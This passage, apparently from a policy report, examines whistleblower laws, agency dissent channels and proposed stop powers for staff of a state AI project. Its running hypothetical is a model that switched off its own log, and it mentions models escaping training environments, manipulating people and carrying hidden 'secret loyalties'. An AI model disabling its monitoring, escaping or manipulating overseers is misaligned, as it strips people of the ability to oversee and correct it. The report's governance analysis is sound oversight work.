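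Neither chamber has voted on the bill itself. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no Senate action after the bill's referral to committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons therefore offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and her co-authors called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They said the amendment extended protection to contractors, though the original bill already covers independent contractors.

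The amendment had probably not come to a vote by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. Negotiators can still add such a provision when they combine the two versions.

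The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Its procurement and research titles list no AI whistleblower section. It is unclear whether a provision survives elsewhere in the text's nine divisions, which include an intelligence authorization act and a division for "other matters".

The same uncertainty applies to a May 2026 proposal from a House Armed Services subcommittee, which might have suited a classified program better. It would create a Defense Department program for reporting and investigating AI incidents, with protection for people who disclose them. The details were vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Such a program could at least give the engineer an office responsible for receiving reports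 like hers.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a separate, much larger draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies the whistleblower bill's procedure and remedies but narrows what a worker may report. It defines an "AI violation" as only a breach of federal law, dropping the whistleblower bill's coverage of security vulnerabilities and failures to respond to danger.

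The draft partly makes up for this by also protecting disclosures "under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b)", the core of the whistleblower law for civil servants. Those paragraphs cover a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though not to national security. They also contain rules on classified information, including protection for disclosures to an inspector general, whom the draft's own list of recipients leaves out. But Congress wrote them for federal employees, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a company engineer.

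Its other provisions could help her indirectly. AI developers would have to report incidents to federal regulators or risk fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which might cover a disabled log. If her company had a duty to report the incident and hid it, she could report a breach of federal law and avoid the argument about danger.

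For government employees, the draft is slightly worse than the original bill. It adopts the standard U.S. Code definition of "person", which lists companies, associations and individuals but not governments. It also drops "agency" from the phrase about business processes, which was the only word that might have helped a civil servant.

The draft would also block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, a stand-alone House bill took up the draft's ideas on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous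 cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whistleblower protection could return in any of these bills, but little time is left in this Congress.

### California's SB 53

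California already has a similar law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and forbids them from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. The table compares SB 53 with the two federal proposals.

| | AI whistleblower bill | Great American AI Act draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones | The same | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
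| **Danger that breaks no law** | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security | Danger to health or safety, by reference to section 2302 | Specific and substantial danger to health or safety from a "catastrophic risk" |
| **Outside recipients** | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The same | California's attorney general, federal authorities |

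Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. If the engineer thought a faulty model could cause an accident that killed 20 people, the federal bill could protect her report, but SB 53 would not. SB 53 would also require her to predict how large a disaster might be when she knows only that a log stopped.

The group of protected workers is small too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who tests models should qualify, but a data center colleague who noticed the same fault might not. Supporters of a narrow law can reply that it concentrates on the events that matter most and the people who understand the risks. However, dangerous faults don't always come to the safety team's attention, which weakens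 that argument.

SB 53 has one advantage in variant C because its phrase "a federal authority" is broad enough to include an inspector general. The engineer could make a lawful classified complaint to one and still claim the state's protection against her company. However, California cannot permit her to share classified facts with its own attorney general, and federal employees cannot use the law against their agencies.

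A more serious exclusion for a state AI project is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The Great American AI Act draft has the same exclusion in its rules for developers, but not in its whistleblower section. If the engineer's company built a model that the military then used lawfully but recklessly, the company could argue that the danger was not a catastrophic risk, however many people it threatened. She would have a better case if the danger arose earlier, for example if the model might escape from the company's computers during training.

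The federal draft might also displace SB 53. Tech Policy Press reads the draft's three-year ban on state rules as covering the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A court could let SB 53's rule against punishing employees stand because it regulates employment, not model development. Otherwise, California's engineers would lose that narrow protection and have to rely on a federal one, which Congress has not yet passed.

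## Dissent channels inside government agencies

The engineer thinks her managers were wrong to approve a model that had switched off its own log. She may not want to accuse anyone, but she wants someone with authority to review the decision. Inspectors general are poorly placed to do that. Michael Horowitz, who then chaired their coordinating council, said in 2018 that they "are not to settle policy disputes", according to POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a study of dissent channels at six federal agencies.

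A dissent channel is made for this kind of request. The engineer would only have to explain why, in her professional judgment, the decision was a mistake. She would not have to show that anyone broke a law or that the danger is substantial and specific.

POGO found two basic types of dissent channel. A reporting channel takes a dissenting view past management to the agency's leaders, who have to do little more than reply. A resolution channel requires the agency to examine and decide the dispute, and exists mostly at agencies where the disputes are technical.

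### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The oldest federal dissent channel, at the State Department, came out of the Vietnam War. Around 1970, a department task force found that staff had no adequate way to get policy ideas to the top, and officers who doubted the war said nobody was listening to them, according to Government Executive's *Decades of Dissent* (2003). More than 50 officers signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them. The department did not, and in 1971 it gave staff a formal right to dissent. Berndt and Holzer, one a department historian and the other a former overseer of the channel, give this history in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

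Any U.S. citizen whom the State Department employs directly may send a dissent message, but contractors may not. The message goes to the policy planning staff, a small strategy office that works for the secretary of state. That office distributes it to senior officials and normally replies within 60 days. For example, in *Dissent Channel Message*, Anthony Lake (1977) acknowledged a memo about releasing unclassified documents, named the person who would coordinate a substantive reply, and listed the recipients of copies, including the secretary and the department's legal adviser.

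Authors of messages in the State Department's dissent channel can classify them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), so secrecy does not prevent staff from using the channel. Under the *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), the department could discipline employees who punished an author or revealed a message to unauthorized staff.

However, the department does not have to reconsider anything. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, told POGO that he could not recall receiving a formal reply. Much later, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Other former staff said that replies may just restate the administration's position.

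David Holmes sent one of the more successful dissent messages in 2013, arguing that the State Department had divided authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way. The message reached the secretary of state, and the diplomats' professional association credited it with prompting a reassessment.

### The travel ban and Kabul messages

In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a memo against President Trump's first ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. It leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The memo's main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, but she believed one colleague had suffered reprisal and quietly retired. The administration replaced that version of the ban only after courts had blocked it, so the memo probably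 had little to do with the change.

In the second message, a safety warning sent in July 2021, twenty-three staff at the embassy in Kabul wrote that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15. Berndt and Holzer recount that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told senators he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. It is hard to say how much the message changed. The day after the staff sent it, the government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, so officials must already have been planning them.

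In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the Kabul message. Blinken at first offered a briefing and a summary, arguing that handing it over would discourage future dissent. After the committee's chairman threatened to hold him in contempt, the department let members read it with the authors' names removed.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides a dispute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, created a resolution channel in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Any employee or contractor can submit a "differing professional opinion" against a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The current procedure, in a directive from the NRC (2023), has five steps:

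1. **Submission.** The employee normally raises the disagreement informally first. She then files a form that describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of ignoring it, and the alternatives. She can also suggest reviewers.
2. **Screening.** The program's manager has ten business days to accept or reject the submission. He may also bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter quickly.
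3. **Panel.** Normally three people review the dispute, one of them from the employee's list. None may have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the position she disputes. They agree a written summary of the issues with her, read records and interview staff. They have 75 business days to report.
4. **Decision.** A senior manager, usually the head of the office that took the original position, has 30 business days to decide and must give written reasons. The panel's conclusions do not bind him.
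5. **Appeal.** An employee has 15 business days to appeal, normally to the agency's top career official, whose decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

The panel is not allowed to consider the author's motives or qualifications. This rule would help the engineer, whose managers might otherwise call her an alarmist. The fourth step would help her less, because the head of the office that approved the model would probably make the final decision on her dissent.

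An employee who wants to stay anonymous can give an unsigned submission to a manager who agrees to act as her surrogate. The surrogate files it and relays questions and answers between her and the panel. The surrogate knows who she is, and the NRC does not accept fully anonymous submissions under this program. If only three people saw the test, a surrogate would not keep the engineer's identity hidden for long.

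The procedure is slow. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to finish an appeal within another 77. If the engineer filed on March 1, she could expect a decision in early September and the result of an appeal in late January. If five sessions a day went unrecorded, the total would pass 900 before the first decision. But the directive allows faster action on urgent cases, and the agency's leaders can step in immediately if public safety is at stake.

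Real cases have taken about as long. On October 6, 2008, an employee disputed how the NRC was closing its review of whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling pumps, a known safety issue. Leeds appointed three reviewers on November 4 (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). The case was on appeal the following July, nine months after it began (NRC, 2010).

The NRC also has a Non-Concurrence Process for staff who object to a draft before the agency adopts it. Objecting at that stage is often better, because nobody has to admit a mistake yet. The process would be too late for the engineer, whose managers have already approved the model.

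### The Energy Department and NASA

The Energy Department created its own version of the NRC process in 2005, after studying a near-accident at a nuclear plant and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Contractor staff can use it and, unlike at the NRC, can appeal to headquarters. This matters because contractors' personnel outnumbered the department's government employees by more than 95,000 to 14,000, according to POGO.

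In some other ways, the Energy Department's version is weaker. The review panel can be a single person, and the first decision-maker can be a senior manager at the contractor. But the decision-maker needs a senior department official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations, a check that the NRC lacks.

The engineer in variant B could use this process only if her concern counted as technical and related to "environment, safety and health". A concern that a model had dropped its log would probably qualify if the model controlled laboratory equipment, but might not if it summarized documents.

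NASA's rule, which also followed the *Columbia* disaster, covers any substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in the agency's best interests. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A manager then decides, and a dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. At least two appeals had gone that far by 2020. Two cases that a NASA safety official helped with took four to seven months.

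NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold in the meantime. A manager can go ahead only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. Under such a rule, the engineer's managers would have to either pause the model or accept responsibility for running it without knowing why the log had stopped.

In variants A and C, the engineer may have no dissent channel. In 2019, two members of Congress tried and failed to give staff of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, a protected way to dissent from department policy. The Project On Government Oversight found in 2020 that the department's civilian employees still lacked one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state AI project to have a resolution channel with surrogates, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

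### How much use the channels get

The table compares the four channels. The usage figures are old, and two of the agencies have no good public count.

| Agency | Can contractors use it? | What the agency must do | Appeal | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | No | Reply | None | Almost nine messages a year, 1972–2017 |
| NRC | Yes | Review and decide | Employees only | A little over three cases a year, 2010–2018 |
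| Energy Department | Yes | Review and decide | Employees and contractors | No figure found |
| NASA | Not stated | Decide | Up to the head of the agency | No central count |

Use of the State Department's channel has depended partly on who was in power. Berndt and Holzer count a record 33 messages in 1977, under President Carter. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) counts 28 in 1977 and five in 1983, under President Reagan, when many officers said they were afraid to use the channel.

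Low use could also be a good sign, since former senior officials told POGO that staff may feel comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways. But when the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) opened a similar channel to its contractors, who lacked easy access to its leaders, they hardly used it either. Poor publicity may partly explain this.

Staff seem more willing to object when they can do so anonymously or before a decision is final. The NRC's process for objecting to drafts received almost 15 cases a year over the period in the table, more than four times as many as its process for final decisions. NASA has a separate safety reporting system, in which staff mail their concerns to an outside contractor who removes their names. It received at least 808 reports in 33 years, about 25 a year. These systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that timing or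 anonymity caused the difference.

Nobody appears to have published the share of dissents that changed a decision. POGO found few public success stories, though it says policy changes and clarifications are "not uncommon" at the NRC. In 2019 an NRC employee lost his first case about reactor fuel, appealed, and got the agency to clarify its policies. A USAID employee's complaint about the lack of Hispanic staff led the agency to change a hiring standard that had screened out applicants without a master's degree. In both cases, the agency could correct the problem without giving up a policy its leaders cared about. The engineer is asking for more, because her managers would have to withdraw a model they want to use.

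### What happened to the dissenters

In a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions at the NRC, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost opportunities for advancement. In a 2013 survey, 75% of those who had objected to drafts said they received a worse performance rating as a result. Few people use these processes, so the percentages may represent only a handful of employees. The results also reflect what respondents believed, not what investigators confirmed.

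Still, such beliefs probably deter others, and at the NRC people who had not dissented also held them. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, a fifth of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager who submitted an opinion himself, complained in 2017 that executives had called such opinions "nuclear bombs".

Some of the harm is also hard to prove. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three opinions, said managers left him out of working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's expert. Managers can always give another reason for choosing someone else. If the engineer stopped being invited to meetings about test results, she would struggle to show that this was punishment.

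Investigators have confirmed a few cases of retaliation at the State Department. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the Dissent Channel to oppose her decision on a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her post. The inspector general did not substantiate the two most recent formal allegations that POGO could find, from 2014 and 2015.

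### Why the legal protection is "untested"

Agencies with dissent channels generally forbid reprisal in their own policies. But an agency can decline to enforce its policy, and an inspector general who confirms a violation can only recommend a remedy. An outside body can order a remedy for a dissenter only if a statute authorizes it.

Section 2302, the law that covers most civil servants, has two provisions that might help dissenters. One protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers. If the engineer in variant B described such a danger in a dissent, this provision would protect her report as it would in any other form. But an employee who only argues that a policy is unwise has not reported any of these things.

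The other provision protects employees who exercise an appeal, complaint or grievance right granted by a law, rule or regulation. The Office of Special Counsel told POGO that it is "untested" whether this covers a dissent channel. A dissenter could argue that an agency directive is a rule and that a differing professional opinion is a kind of complaint, particularly where the directive allows an appeal. The agency could reply that the provision has typically applied to formal grievances and legal appeals, in which employees seek a remedy for themselves. The dissenter's argument looks harder to make for the State Department's channel, because its users get a reply rather than a ruling.

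POGO wants Congress to resolve the doubt by listing dissent channels in the statute. That would not help the engineer in variant A, because section 2302 excludes the NSA. It would also not define what counts as an official channel, so a new project would have to establish its own channel by a formal rule rather than an email from the director.

### Open letters in 2025 and 2026

Some federal employees have recently dissented in public rather than through internal channels. In summer 2025, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed an open "declaration of dissent" that accused the administration of disregarding science and intimidating staff. The agency said it would not tolerate career employees who undermined the administration's agenda. It put close to 150 signers on leave and investigated them (Bogardus, 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*).

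In September 2025 the EPA suspended about 100 employees who had signed a letter of dissent for two weeks without pay. It had also fired nine probationary employees and told six others it intended to remove them, according to their union's count in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025).

EPA managers disciplined the signers even though the agency's ethics officials had found that the signers were within their rights, as Bogardus (2026) reported in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*. One of the agency's employment lawyers had also advised against any personnel action, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk‘ warning*.

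Other agencies treated signers of similar letters more leniently than the EPA did. NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined no signers, and most at the National Institutes of Health faced no adverse action. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. This comparison comes from PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility), a group that represents some of the fired EPA staff. If it is right, the treatment of dissenters depended more on their agency's leadership than on their conduct.

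The fired employees have had to rely on slow remedies. Six filed free-speech claims with the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB*, 2025). Seven former employees then sued for reinstatement in July 2026, arguing that the agency had picked them because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). The agency had also ended its union contract, which removed the union's main way of contesting discipline. The union alleges in a lawsuit that the agency did this partly to make it easier to punish the signers (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026).

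The engineer could not sign a letter about a classified test, and the EPA's signers were not using an internal channel, so the signers' treatment is only indirect evidence of how a secret project would treat her. But staff who see colleagues suspended for signing a letter may well doubt a promise that confidential dissent is safe.

The State Department shows signs of such caution. Orientation for new staff no longer covers the Dissent Channel, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*. The diplomats' union, AFSA, received 1,061 responses to a survey in August and September 2026. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports that some respondents described pressure to make their reports fit Washington's political views and said that unwelcome news went unreported. The union is critical of the administration, and unhappy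 members may have been more likely to respond.

### Do the channels tame dissent?

A dissent channel might make an organization less likely to change course. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had worked in the Johnson White House, described how. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalating the war, and his colleagues regularly invited him to say so. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right and his colleagues could feel they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued.

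The economist Albert Hirschman built on Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organization can try to change it from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Once an official becomes the recognized dissenter, Hirschman argued, colleagues can predict his objections and discount them. The official also gives up his strongest source of influence, the threat to resign in protest, because he keeps hoping to do some good by staying.

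The origins of the State Department's channel fit this criticism. William Macomber, who led the department's reforms, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". The Nixon administration told reporters that the channel would give ordinary diplomats more influence, a claim that The Foreign Service Journal (2011) calls a distortion. A group of younger officers objected at the time that nobody had to act on the messages. Leaders of a state AI project could similarly assure Congress that they had fully considered the engineer's view after only sending her a polite reply.

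The main reply to this criticism is that a written dissent creates a record. Leaders who receive one cannot later say that nobody warned them, and they may take more care if they expect someone to read it after a failure. The House committee knew what to ask for in 2023 because the Kabul staff had put their warning in writing. Berndt and Holzer add that messages that changed nothing at first have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. They are in a position to know, but they give no recent examples because those messages are still classified.

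A recorded dissent has little effect if an agency's leaders control who can read it. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticized American policy before the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed Boyatt's words with other material to disguise them. The public did not see the original for more than 30 years. A special access program could keep a dissent about an AI model secret for just as long, too late to help anyone decide whether to run the model.

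Thomson's criticism applies less to a resolution channel. The NRC's decision-maker must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow, and the agency keeps the file for 30 years. A NASA manager who overrides a dissent accepts responsibility for the risk before anything goes wrong. Either duty gives a manager a reason to reconsider while the decision can still be changed.

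Using such a channel also need not limit the engineer's other options. NRC staff can still go to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, whether or not they have submitted an opinion. If her project had the same rule and she later filed a complaint, the inspector general could start with the panel's findings and her managers' written reasons, instead of her account alone of a log that does not exist.

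## Designing dissent and stop powers for a state AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse has published the fullest design for handling safety concerns in a state AI project, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Under her design, technical teams would have to report dangerous capabilities and would have an emergency line to the president. They could contest decisions before a panel, and any team could halt a training run. A safety board would have the final say on the riskiest steps.

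### From a required report to a halt

Teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability the project had listed in advance. They would also report whenever the project's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set multiple. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, OpenAI's safety policy set that multiple at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If a project's effective compute grew 64-fold, it would file six of these reports at OpenAI's multiple and two at Google DeepMind's.

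If a program lists the faults that staff must report, they don't have to decide whether to report those faults, though the list can include only faults that somebody foresaw. If the list included an AI system disabling its own monitoring, for example, an engineer's team would have to report a missing log whatever her managers thought of it, and she would be doing her job instead of complaining.

The emergency line would copy CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write messages too, and suggests that the NSA run the AI version. That would be a poor choice in variant A, because the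 agency in charge of the project would also control the line for warnings about it.

For less urgent disagreements, she would borrow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panel procedure.

The halt has no equivalent in the dissent channels that agencies run today. A junior technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, could order an immediate stop without a manager's consent. She would call a single point of contact, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the technician would have to justify the stop to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the safety board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear of it within several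 more hours. The board would decide whether to resume.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would give the safety board its powers by statute. The board would be made up of technical experts and modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but this one could forbid the project from training a larger model or starting to use a new one. Before each step, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority, so if that meant four votes out of five, two members could block it.

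### When the leaders are the danger

This design works best if leaders act sensibly once they know about a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for a power grab by its own members, but under her design, reports and alarms still go to the project's leadership and the president.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by the research nonprofit Forethought, is about how a few leaders might use advanced AI to seize power. They could, for instance, train a model with a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of serving one person. An engineer who discovered such a loyalty would achieve nothing by reporting it to that person.

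Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any centralized project. Many employees, lawmakers from all major parties and independent auditors would know what its models could do and who was using them. Whistleblower protection would be a backup if these measures failed. Forethought would also avoid centralization unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A single project with a large lead would know far more than outsiders about how to hide a secret loyalty in its models, so outsiders could hardly check them.

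Wide sharing makes leaks and theft more likely, and Forethought accepts that some information has to stay with a trusted group. But a dissent channel could easily combine the two approaches by keeping Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure and adding recipients whom the project's leaders do not control.

Some proposals would put those recipients outside the country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors a multinational project partly because it could stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have an international body run confidential reporting channels that people could use anonymously. The treaty would ban governments from firing, charging or imprisoning people for making a report. An American engineer who sent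 classified test results to such a body today could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, so Congress would have to change the criminal law first. Congress seems very unlikely to do that for a project meant to beat a foreign rival.

### Who judges a dissent, and how quickly

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panels. They would have the right access and some independence from the technical managers. But the team would also receive the capability reports, so if it had read about the missing log and done nothing, its members would be judging their own inaction.

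A mixed panel would avoid this. One member could come from internal audit, one from a technical team with no stake in the decision, and one from outside the project, such as a cleared scientist at a national laboratory. The engineer could choose one member from a list of people with access. In a small special access program that list might be very short, and the project would have to clear outsiders in advance.

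The panel would also need the power to order new tests. Without them, it could only choose between the engineer's opinion and her managers'. The safety board should make the final decision, rather than the head of the office that approved the model, who has a reason to defend the approval.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's timetable would be far too slow. Suppose the panel had 14 days and the safety board another seven. If the model stayed in use and five sessions a day went unrecorded, there would be 105 unrecorded sessions by the final decision, compared with more than 900 under the Commission's timetable. Fourteen days may not be enough to find out why the log stopped, but the panel would only have to decide whether people could safely use the model in the meantime.

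The consequences of missing a deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. The officials who delayed the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard faced no consequences for the delay. If the disputed model stayed out of use until the panel ruled, the project's leaders would press for a quick ruling. But staff who dislike a decision could then block it for weeks just by filing a form. Letting the panel lift the hold after an initial review, within three days for example, would limit the damage from a weak dissent.

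### Lawyers, outside copies and a statute

An engineer who is unsure whether she may describe a test to an inspector general needs legal advice, and she can't get it from a lawyer who isn't allowed to hear what happened. The project could have a small group of private lawyers cleared in advance and paid from a fund that its managers do not control. Security officers would reasonably object to every additional person who knows the project's secrets, but a worker who guesses wrong about the rules is also a security risk. The lawyers would need protection too, because a lawyer who can lose her access for annoying the project may become cautious.

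Evidence from past whistleblowers supports giving staff both legal advice and an outside recipient for their reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence, including three from the NSA. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their organization, but over 80% made their last one to someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Many also doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

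The sample is small and includes only people who became well known. It leaves out everyone whose managers listened the first time, so it can't show how often internal reports fail. It does suggest that people whose reports get no result look for someone more independent, and in a classified program, telling that person can be a crime.

Copying each dissent automatically would give them that independent reader without their having to search for one. When the engineer filed her dissent, the system could also send it straight to an inspector general, much as the CRITIC system delivered a warning to all its recipients at once. Nobody would have to forward it or issue security instructions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan. That office would be a natural recipient.

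It is harder to decide whether Congress should also get a copy. Managers may become defensive, and staff may hold back, if every technical argument goes straight to politicians. A president might also claim that the Constitution lets him control who sees classified information. A reasonable compromise would be to send the file to the intelligence committees once the safety board had ruled or missed its deadline. The committees would see fewer disputes, but each would come with test results and written reasons.

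The channel also needs protection in statute. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if Congress adds dissent channels to the whistleblower law for civil servants, it has to make the same change for contractors. Section 3234, which covers intelligence staff, would also need that change.

The halt creates a separate legal problem. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something, and an engineer who stops a training run has also interrupted other people's work. Her manager could say he punished her for the lost time, not for the report. The nearest precedent is *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a right lets a worker refuse her own task but not shut down a whole project. The engineer is also in no physical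 danger from a missing log. Congress would have to name the halt in the statute, protect anyone who used it in good faith, and extend that protection to their security clearance.

### What company channels and embedded evaluators offer

AI companies already have internal reporting policies. OpenAI published one in October 2024 that included an anonymous hotline. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy to the executive in charge of it, or to the company's board if the report was about that executive. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

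The monthly update is worth copying, since people who hear nothing assume nobody is acting. But none of these policies appears to offer a panel, a reasoned decision and an appeal, so they are closer to the State Department's channel than to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

They also leave staff unsure whom they may talk to outside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. They denied mishandling information and said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI called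 their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The public accounts do not settle who is right. In a state AI project, a similar dispute could end in a prosecution, so staff would need to know exactly which outsider they could lawfully tell.

Embedded evaluators might fill that role. They are outside experts who work inside a company, with access to its unreleased models, records and staff. Outside testers used to see mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also controlled what testers published under the older arrangement. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications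 and legal team had to approve METR's post.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The next month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them.

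OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The program appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The published terms show what a classified project would have to change:

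- **Choosing the evaluators.** OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A government would also have to clear its evaluators, which would give it an easy way to exclude a critic. Someone outside the project should make that decision and give reasons for a refusal.
- **Reporting the findings.** Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Every model in a state AI project could fall into that category, so a public report would say very little. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A state project's evaluators could similarly report in full to the safety board and the intelligence committees.
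- **Using what staff say.** Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This keeps rumors out of public reports. Applied to secret reports as well, it could silence the engineer.
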